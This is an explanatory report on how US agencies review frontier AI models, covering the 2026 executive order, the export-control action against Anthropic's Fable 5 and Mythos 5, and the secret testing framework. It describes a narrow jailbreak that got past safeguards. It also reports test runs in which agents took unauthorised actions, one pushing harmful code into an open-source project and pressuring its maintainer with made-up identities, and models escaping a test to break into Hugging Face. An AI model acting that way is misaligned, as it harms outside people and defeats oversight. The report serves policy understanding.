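# How AI Companies Deal with the US Government during Safety Reviews and Regulatory Disputes

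## Which US agencies review AI models and what they can order

In the United States, a company can release a new AI model without the federal government's permission because no statute requires a licence. The government instead relies on voluntary arrangements, under which companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google let government testers try their most capable systems early, and on export law, which the Commerce Department can use to compel a company to act. Both concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Government testing of these models before the public can use them is usually called pre-release testing.

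In June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an order describing a voluntary review system, the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and two of the company's newest products became unavailable worldwide. The offices that run voluntary tests are separate from those that can compel companies to act, and a company may have to deal with all of them at once.

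### The offices involved

A company's official point of contact is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Department of Commerce. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The page uses the center's new name, adopted after Trump directed federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The center did most of its work that year under the older name, including signing new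 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover evaluations before deployment (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

CAISI's mandate does not let it block or delay a model. If its testers dislike what they find, they can tell the company and other officials. CAISI is also a fairly weak institution. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

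The National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals-intelligence and code-breaking agency, is responsible for the classified work. Its director decides which models are capable enough in cyber operations to fall under the June order's review scheme.

Two White House offices formally have an advisory role: the Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios. But they seem to have become more involved in testing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports, citing The Information, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage CAISI as early as the spring. By October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men.

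Treasury leads the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, and Secretary Scott Bessent has taken a large personal part in AI security. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, called the choice of Treasury "deeply concerning" because neither AI nor cybersecurity is among the department's core competencies, CIO Dive reported. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted with enough urgency.

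The June order gives no role to the National Security Council, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, although one would expect the council to settle such a dispute. In October Trump added another body, a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Bessent and Vice President JD Vance, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. A company will have trouble identifying a single official whose approval is final.

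### The executive order of June 2

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is three pages long and deals almost entirely with cyber capabilities, meaning how well a model can find security flaws in software and break into computers. It does not mention biological weapons.

Section 3 of the order gave Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency) sixty days to set up a scheme for reviewing models. They were to start with a classified benchmarking process, a set of secret tests that measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities and fix the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and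 others from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. The order doesn't include Commerce among those to be consulted on that decision, and it doesn't mention CAISI at all. Because the threshold isn't public, developers have to ask whether a model is covered, and officials share their assessments "as appropriate".

The same three bodies also had to design a voluntary framework. A participating developer can ask whether a model still under development counts as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early to use in securing critical infrastructure.

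Under the signed order, the government's testing period of up to thirty days comes before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* instead describes it as a window before public release, cut from ninety days in an earlier draft after industry representatives argued that the longer period would slow their products. The order sets no minimum testing period and no date for public release. If testers discover that a model writes working attack code, the order does not require the developer to delay release. Officials finished the framework in August, but the White House had still not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared the following month.

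Section 2 of the order sets up the clearinghouse. Companies and agencies that scan the same software with powerful models will tend to find the same flaws, and someone has to check which ones are real and decide which to patch first. The order assigns that job to Treasury, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and infrastructure operators participate voluntarily. The clearinghouse has no authority over whether a model is released.

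Under the order, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer limits only what officials may do under section 3, and does not guarantee that companies can release models without permission. Section 5 preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency", so Commerce kept whatever powers it had before the order. A company could not rely on the order to sue either, because another clause denies that it creates any enforceable right.

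### What Commerce can compel

An export control is a legal restriction on passing a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and related regulations. BIS applies some controls through a published list of items. It can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which confidentially notifies a single company that it now needs a licence to export something, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

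Anthropic received such a letter on June 12. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the company now needed a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere access to its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic replied that it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, and it switched both models off for everyone.

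The letter could apply to people in the United States because of the deemed-export rule. Suppose an Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco receives a copy of controlled source code from a colleague. The law treats this as an export to India, even though the code has not left the United States, and the colleague needs any licence that would be required to send it there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* explains that the rule would not apply if the engineer were a permanent resident or a naturalized citizen.

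It is much less certain whether any of this covers a chatbot. When the same engineer types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer, she never sees the model's source code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. BIS's record suggests that this doesn't count as releasing the technology to her. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export. A bill now before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS doesn't already have it.

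The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Commerce would most likely reply by pointing to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own system on the answers. On this argument, access amounts to much the same thing as a transfer. The essay responds that engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from object code (the version of a program that a machine runs), yet the Code of Federal Regulations excludes object code from its definition of deemed exports (*15 C.F.R. § 734.13*). This is a fair point about how the rule is drafted but a weaker one about risk, because Anthropic itself has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract capabilities through distillation.

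Commerce's letter also reached further than the legal grounds it cited. One of the two provisions concerns military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered all foreigners worldwide. Mayer Brown acknowledges that the concern about hostile intelligence services has a factual basis, given reports about the models' offensive abilities, but finds no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on it. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In a June 18 letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), House members asked whether Commerce had first gone through the interagency and public-notice process they believe the statute requires. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none, S&P Global (2026)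 reported.

The Harvard Law Review essay considers Treasury's sanctions authority an even weaker legal basis than the one Commerce used. Treasury's sanctions office is the obvious alternative to Commerce because its Russia sanctions already extend to some cloud services, but the sanctions statute bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

The legal doubts are serious, but an order of doubtful legality still binds the company that receives it. Anthropic therefore obeyed the letter within hours, even though it disputed it.

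### Fable, Mythos and the language of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic opened Fable 5, the more heavily guarded product, to all users and kept Mythos 5 for the partners in Glasswing, its restricted-access programme. The argument over Fable 5 was therefore mostly about whether members of the public could get past its safeguards and use the abilities they block.

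One common safeguard is the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors a conversation and blocks requests or answers it flags as dangerous. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to block. Some jailbreaks unlock only one behaviour. Universal jailbreaks are far more worrying because a single technique unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. In red-teaming, testers from the company, a government or an outside firm search for ways around a model's safeguards.

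The June dispute centred on the difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the technique that had alarmed officials as essentially a request that the model read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and called it narrow. Anthropic added that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though it expected that people would eventually find them for the industry's safeguards.

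### The main events of 2026

- From February: the Pentagon and Anthropic are in open dispute over military use of the company's models.
- April 7: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5.
- June 2: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- June 9: Anthropic launches Fable 5.
- June 12: Commerce imposes the export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- June 30: Commerce lifts the order.
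- July 8: the government clears OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for general release.
- August: officials complete the voluntary framework.
- December: news breaks that the NSA has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research.

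## Giving agencies access before release

A pre-release review usually has five steps. The company tells an agency that a model is coming and gives the agency's testers access to it. The testers run their own tests and report back, and the company then decides whether to launch. Because the process is voluntary, the company has a lot of choice about how each step goes, and reviews range from a courtesy call to long joint work on the model's defences.

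### How the practice began

The practice began in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, then a new office within NIST, access to their major models before and after release. That autumn the institute and its British counterpart ran their first joint tests, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later tested OpenAI's o1. Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed the American office CAISI in June 2025. The British body, founded in 2023, is now called the AI Security Institute. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Bloomberg considers it the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models.

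In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government testers its systems at several stages of development and in non-public configurations, along with internal security information and data from its safety classifiers (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The testers looked for ways around the safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response to what they found.

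In May 2026 NIST announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. As *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* points out, this was a sharp reversal for a White House that had been hands-off until then. The White House doesn't seem to have been ready for the announcement. CAISI was ordered to take it down shortly after it went up because the June executive order was still under negotiation, according to a person familiar with the matter in Axios' *AI+ Government*. Officials including National Cyber Director Cairncross also directed CAISI to stop publishing its reports, Gizmodo reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. The center could continue testing, but a company whose model did well would have no new government report to show anyone who later questioned the release.

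### What the company decides

How early a company gives notice depends mostly on how much it thinks a delay would cost. Companies had wanted the June order to allow 14 days of government testing instead of 30, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026). A shorter wait helps them commercially because a finished model earns nothing before release and a rival may launch first. The argument for a longer period is that safeguards are much easier to change before launch than after, as Ticong notes. If testers find a serious flaw two days before the announced date, the company must either postpone an advertised launch or release a model with a known flaw.

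The company also chooses which version of the model is tested. Testing an early checkpoint, a copy saved partway through development, gives everyone more time, but the results can quickly go out of date. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the UK institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. About a month later, a newer checkpoint finished that simulation in six of ten attempts and a second one, which no model had completed before, in three of ten, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With only ten attempts each time, the rise from three to six could be partly luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the result on the second simulation, and an official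 who relied on the April results would have underestimated what the model could do by May.

This is a reason to give agencies a nearly final product, which is reportedly what the government now wants. But testing that late leaves the least time to fix problems. A company that can manage the extra work does best to give access at several stages, as Anthropic described in 2025, so that testers can find problems early and then check the version customers will get.

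Testers need the safeguards off to learn what the model could do for someone who had already bypassed them, and on to learn how hard they are to bypass. Officials need to know both for a pair such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Testing without safeguards carries its own risks. In July the UK institute gave Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off the companies' cyber safeguards. Ticong reports that the institute's researchers recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case, an agent submitted harmful code to an open-source project outside the test and used made-up identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test. Anthropic still paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment. A company that agrees to such a test should probably settle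 beforehand who is responsible for containing the model.

Of a company's choices about access, outsiders see least of what documentation it shares. Testers who know how a classifier works and which requests it tends to miss can target its weak points instead of guessing. The same documents would be just as useful to an attacker who stole them, so a company has some reason to withhold them until it trusts the agency's security. The terms now in force seem to address this worry. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on August 4 that models under review would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them.

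The same terms would limit employees' access to the model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, a 30-day review would interrupt companies' internal use of unreleased models, even if it didn't delay the launch. The limit could also improve safety by covering internal use, which Nolan notes many earlier proposals for governing AI overlooked.

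The company has little say over the tests themselves. For the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, testers tried the model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a system to find hidden text, and on longer simulated attacks. The institute had been making such tests harder since 2023 to keep up with the models. Once the company receives the testers' feedback, it can fix what they found or decide that a finding is too minor to delay the launch. Either way, it is sensible to write down the reasons, since an official who sees the same finding later may consider it more serious.

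### Whether officials had approved Fable 5

The last step is the decision to launch, and Anthropic and the administration came away from the review with different ideas of what it had settled. According to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, the company told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on June 9, and the government did not object. Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that it had worked with the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own teams to red-team Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total in the weeks before launch. Because that total combines everyone's work, it doesn't show how much testing the US government did.

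On this account, officials knew the release date and had tried to break the safeguards, so Anthropic could reasonably think that anyone with an objection would have raised it. Axios's sources for the government's side are also anonymous. One official said any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration so that the national security agencies could first harden their own systems. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" in how Anthropic handled the release, and said the company should have fixed the reported jailbreak or paused access when it learned of the problem.

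These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Axios reported no denial that Anthropic had given notice, and its source close to Anthropic said only that the government had not objected, not that it had agreed. The two sides disagree about whether giving notice and hearing no objection counts as approval. Anthropic treated it as clearance to go ahead, while the official seems to have meant a decision by the administration to approve the release, which nobody had made.

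It is hard to see how Anthropic could have obtained approval. Trump had signed the executive order only a week before the launch, and the procedure the official wanted such models to go through did not yet exist. CAISI, the office with the longest record of testing Anthropic's models, could not give approval, and the part of Commerce that could restrict a model did not have to take part in the tests. Axios' source did not say which office had received the notices. An official who stays silent may be satisfied, but she may also not have read the message, or may believe the decision belongs to another department.

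Before release, a company can write to each office that might later object, state the launch date and version, attach the test results, and request a reply by a set date. A favourable reply would not bind the Commerce Department, but it would make it much harder for officials to say afterwards that the company had not taken them seriously.

Companies do have a decent argument against asking for approval. Asking treats the government as if it had a veto, which no statute gives it, and an official with nothing to gain from a launch will find it easier to refuse than to consent. Before June 12, a company could reasonably have chosen not to ask. After Commerce had forced Fable 5 off the market, every developer could see the risk of relying on officials' silence. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to officials two weeks later, they responded by asking it to restrict the launch.

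### The framework of August 2026

The voluntary framework was supposed to replace this guesswork with a procedure. On August 3 a White House official said it was complete by the deadline, but the White House would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials presented it to the industry. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies were among those present. Google also attended. Nolan writes that the companies that attended agreed to the arrangement.

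The public knows the framework's terms only through people who were there or who spoke to those who were. According to Nolan, it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk, but her source said that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Participating developers should submit these models in as close to launch-ready form as possible. Officials from several parts of the administration then conduct the review. No single agency is in charge, so a company could complete the review without knowing which agency's lack of response should concern it.

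The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, it states explicitly that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told the industry they might include such models later. The exemption seems backwards, because a company can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The period before release therefore matters even more for open models. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, offered a practical reply, telling Axios that voluntary cooperation was never the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. That is true of Chinese laboratories, but it does not explain why American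 developers of open models should be exempt.

A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". A legal analysis on Mondaq similarly argues that a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and a loss of reputation, so taking part may be close to mandatory in practice.

Taking part in the framework is harder when its rules are secret. The companies had seen a draft and sent back edits, but officials at the August meeting did not let them scan or photograph the final text, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9, so they now rely essentially on memory. Two companies may well remember a term differently, and neither has a copy it can use to show an official that it followed the framework. Firms that officials did not brief are even worse off, and people in the industry told Semafor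 that these firms might not opt in because they knew too little about what they would be joining.

Mitchell reports that defenders of the secrecy cite national security and say the document is still evolving. There is some reason to keep the test itself secret, because a developer who knew exactly what it contained could train a model to score just under the threshold. But Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that while there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, there were none to hide how the programme works. The government could disclose how long the review lasts, which officials take part and how a company's data is protected without helping anybody to cheat.

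To obtain the framework's text, the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon produced 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In mid-September, the group agreed to narrow its request to four categories of records, the first being the framework itself.

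Despite that agreement, the administration declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Office of the National Cyber Director sent the refusal in a letter of October 30. The accompanying index lists 30 records totaling 60 pages, all of them withheld, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One is a seven-page Word document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cites three exemptions for it, covering classified information, material that another statute makes confidential, and privileged deliberation inside the government. If this is the text that officials presented on August 4, the claim of internal deliberation looks weak, because outsiders had already read and edited a draft. The classification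 claim may be stronger, since showing a classified text to selected people does not declassify it.

Axios found that the final version of the text contained no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that advanced models cause before release, although OpenAI had disclosed weeks earlier that two of its models had escaped a closed test and broken into the developer platform Hugging Face. On October 9, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

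### Releases since September

According to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), new frontier models were already going through the secret review when the lawsuit began. Six such models came out in September. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on September 22. A senior administration official told Politico that a US review before other governments get access "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The scheme is voluntary, but this wording suggests that officials now expect to see every such model.

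Mythos 5.1 is the best example of the government staying involved after launch. Anthropic offered the model only to a set of US organisations and said it was coordinating with the government to widen access at home and abroad. These organisations get access through two vetting programmes, one for defensive security professionals and one for life scientists, and Anthropic said it had developed the latter with the government, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. So a company that launches on its chosen date may still have to negotiate with the government over who can use the product.

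### The test that Britain did not get

The UK institute was not among the organisations that tried Mythos 5.1 before its release. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute until after launch. The Next Web, relaying the story, added that Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision. The closest Anthropic came to giving a reason was the line in its launch post about US organisations.

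A fuller explanation came from Washington about three weeks later, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises both reports. An administration official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models, and gave another reason: "they're American companies". Anthropic declined to comment.

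The request probably explains why Mythos 5.1 came out without a British test. Ticong fairly objects that Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected US organisations, yet the UK institute still tested it. The institute also tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, in the same week that Mythos 5.1 came out. Both tests fit a rule that the US government goes first better than they fit a ban on British testing. The US government had finished with Mythos 5 by the end of June, before the British tests in July, and it may have finished with Astra in time too. The trouble in those July tests is another possible motive, since it led Anthropic to pause some outside cyber evaluations, but nobody involved has said that it played a part.

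Whatever the reason, the decision is almost the reverse of the one over Fable 5. In June Anthropic launched without Washington's explicit approval, but in September it seems to have given up a test by a respected foreign agency because Washington preferred that it wait. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that the British institute has more overall capacity than CAISI, The Next Web reported. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British national strategy that relied on the institute for more than another two years "unserious".

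McBride was too pessimistic in the short run. On October 11 The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again share models with the UK institute before release. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed the next day that the institute would keep its early access, and said he was "very confident" that it could test the latest models. When asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

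## Answering an agency's alarm in the first hours

A model can go through government testing and still alarm officials after launch, when far more people start looking for its weak points. The company then has only hours to respond. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, and by late Friday evening its customers could no longer use it. Most of the public account comes from anonymous officials and people close to Anthropic and Amazon. These sources disagree about how the alarm started, how Anthropic responded and what officials had shown it.

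### The earlier dispute over Mythos

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. Through its Glasswing programme, Anthropic had been giving selected organisations access to Mythos so that they could find flaws in their own software. The administration approved a list of 111 organisations, but Anthropic later told officials it had given access to about 50 more. *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, an Asia Business Daily article relaying a Washington Post story, reports that officials began to consider export controls when the company took several days to name the additions. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that some outlets identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was "no basis" for linking it with China.

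The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls over this access, according to Axios' *They screwed us*. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company cut off the telecom company without any such threat. The access ended, and Commerce imposed no controls at that point. But the Post reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out.

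Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* suggests that the June 12 order may have been "locked and loaded" by then. That claim goes beyond the evidence, since one agency can want controls without the administration having decided on them. Gizmodo also points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, whose story makes Amazon's role look smaller. But Axios reported the earlier threat from the White House, so the Post isn't the only source for the dispute.

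The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. Officials insist this had nothing to do with the June order. But some of them had argued for giving the company another chance, and one official told Axios afterwards that those people were having second thoughts: "They screwed us." Treasury Secretary Bessent had helped bring Anthropic back into contact with the White House, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*. He also received Amazon's warning.

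### Amazon's warning on June 11

Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, GeekWire reports. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 after the launch and got it to give information useful in cyberattacks, which its safeguards were supposed to withhold. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan.

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials about something else. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy brought up the finding and that the officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent, which he did the same day. He told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models.

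On this account, the warning reached the government almost by accident. But Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Both could be true if officials had asked for Amazon's opinion of Fable 5 and Jassy gave it on a call arranged for another purpose. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that it is also unclear whether the White House had asked for the tests themselves. Amazon has said only that governments often "seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that it does not share the details.

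Jassy's motive is hard to judge. More than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter came from Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), so Amazon had a lot to lose from damaging the company. Fortune's charitable explanation is that Amazon was unnerved by what it saw in Fable 5, but it adds that some analysts are more cynical. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected export controls to follow. Jassy's remark about other companies' models suggests his worry was general, but officials acted against only one company.

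Axios reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. In its statement that Friday, Anthropic said it understood that the government had received one narrow potential jailbreak. The other companies may have been passing on Amazon's finding, or officials may have had reports that Anthropic had never seen. A company in this position should ask early how many separate findings there are, because six reports of the same bypass are much weaker evidence than reports of six different ones.

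### The calls on June 12

On Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Cairncross, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss the model. Officials told Politico that after the meeting they tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and heard that he was at a wellness retreat. An Anthropic spokesperson called the retreat story "absolutely false".

A person close to the company told Politico that officials first asked for Amodei around noon, that Anthropic offered them other senior leaders in the meantime, and that he was on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes. A source close to Anthropic gave Fox Business a figure of 15 minutes, but that seems to refer to the company's executives in general. Amodei's response time would ordinarily be short for a chief executive, but it was nearly as long as the deadline the company was about to get.

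Axios' source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details. A senior White House official gave Politico a different account, saying the administration had turned to export controls only "after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic denied that officials had begged or asked to work together, and said there was "just a declared 90 minute deadline".

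The times partly reconcile these accounts. The ninety minutes ran from 1 p.m. to 2:30, and the Commerce Department's letter did not arrive until 5:21, so the hours of discussion that officials describe could have taken place even if the first demand was as abrupt as Anthropic's side says. An official's claim to Axios that the talks had gone on for hours "early Friday" is harder to reconcile, because officials told Politico that the first attempt to reach Amodei came after the morning meeting.

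Amodei spoke with about half a dozen senior officials over three calls, including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Lutnick. He assumed there had been a misunderstanding, defended the safeguards and argued that the bypass was narrow. Bessent and Cairncross were not persuaded. Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to the senior White House official.

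Amodei may have thought it a misunderstanding partly because Anthropic believed it had permission. Its side now claims more than a lack of objection from officials. The company told Axios that it had received explicit approval to deploy Fable 5, and a person close to it said the same to Reuters, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Neither story names the official who gave the approval. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new executive order. If so, officials probably expected more deference after the launch than a company would normally show.

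Amodei's own warnings also counted against him. White House officials had heard him compare the dangers of Anthropic's technology to those of a nuclear bomb, and they were baffled that he would not take the system down over a known vulnerability. His position was consistent, since someone can think a technology is very dangerous and still think a particular flaw is minor. But that distinction is hard to explain by phone in an afternoon to officials who have already heard the warnings.

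Lutnick also called Amodei that day, at President Trump's direction, a US official told Axios. Lutnick said that the company had to resolve the issue fast and that a letter imposing export controls was coming. Axios' Anthropic source places some of the company's conversations after this call, so Amodei made at least part of his case after the government had announced what it would do.

### Whether Anthropic refused

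On Saturday David Sacks, a Trump adviser and the administration's former AI czar, wrote on X that officials had warned Anthropic of the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix it or pull the model, Tom's Hardware reported. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's initial position was "no, we're not going to do anything". People close to Anthropic told Axios and Fox Business that the company had never refused to resolve the problem.

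The senior White House official's description to Politico fits neither version perfectly. An executive who asks for more time and information has declined to withdraw the model by the deadline, but he has not refused to fix it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this case heatedly in *The Once And Future Fable #2*. As he reads the reports, the "lack of seriousness" officials complained of amounted to asking for details within 90 minutes on a Friday afternoon. He leaves out that Anthropic was also telling officials the finding was not serious. To officials who think there is an emergency, a request for information from someone who has already dismissed the problem sounds a lot like a refusal.

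Anthropic's complaint that officials showed it no evidence needs some qualification too. In its statement that night, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter contained no specifics. But it also said it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed was the basis for the order. If Amazon did warn Anthropic before Jassy spoke to Bessent, Anthropic had some idea of the bypass before officials called. It still lacked the government's reasoning, including why officials thought the bypass was so dangerous and whether they had other grounds for concern.

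Officials may well have had grounds other than the jailbreak. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the administration acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House had not raised this in its conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. Gizmodo guesses that the group was the Korean telecom company. If so, officials had raised the matter weeks earlier and may have thought they didn't need to repeat it. If the suspicion still worried them, Amodei could have won the argument about the jailbreak and still received the letter.

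### What the government had tested for itself

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, took part in some of Friday's calls. When a House committee asked him in July about Jassy's role, he would neither confirm nor deny it. According to S&P Global, he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said the work was done elsewhere in Commerce and pointed to CAISI.

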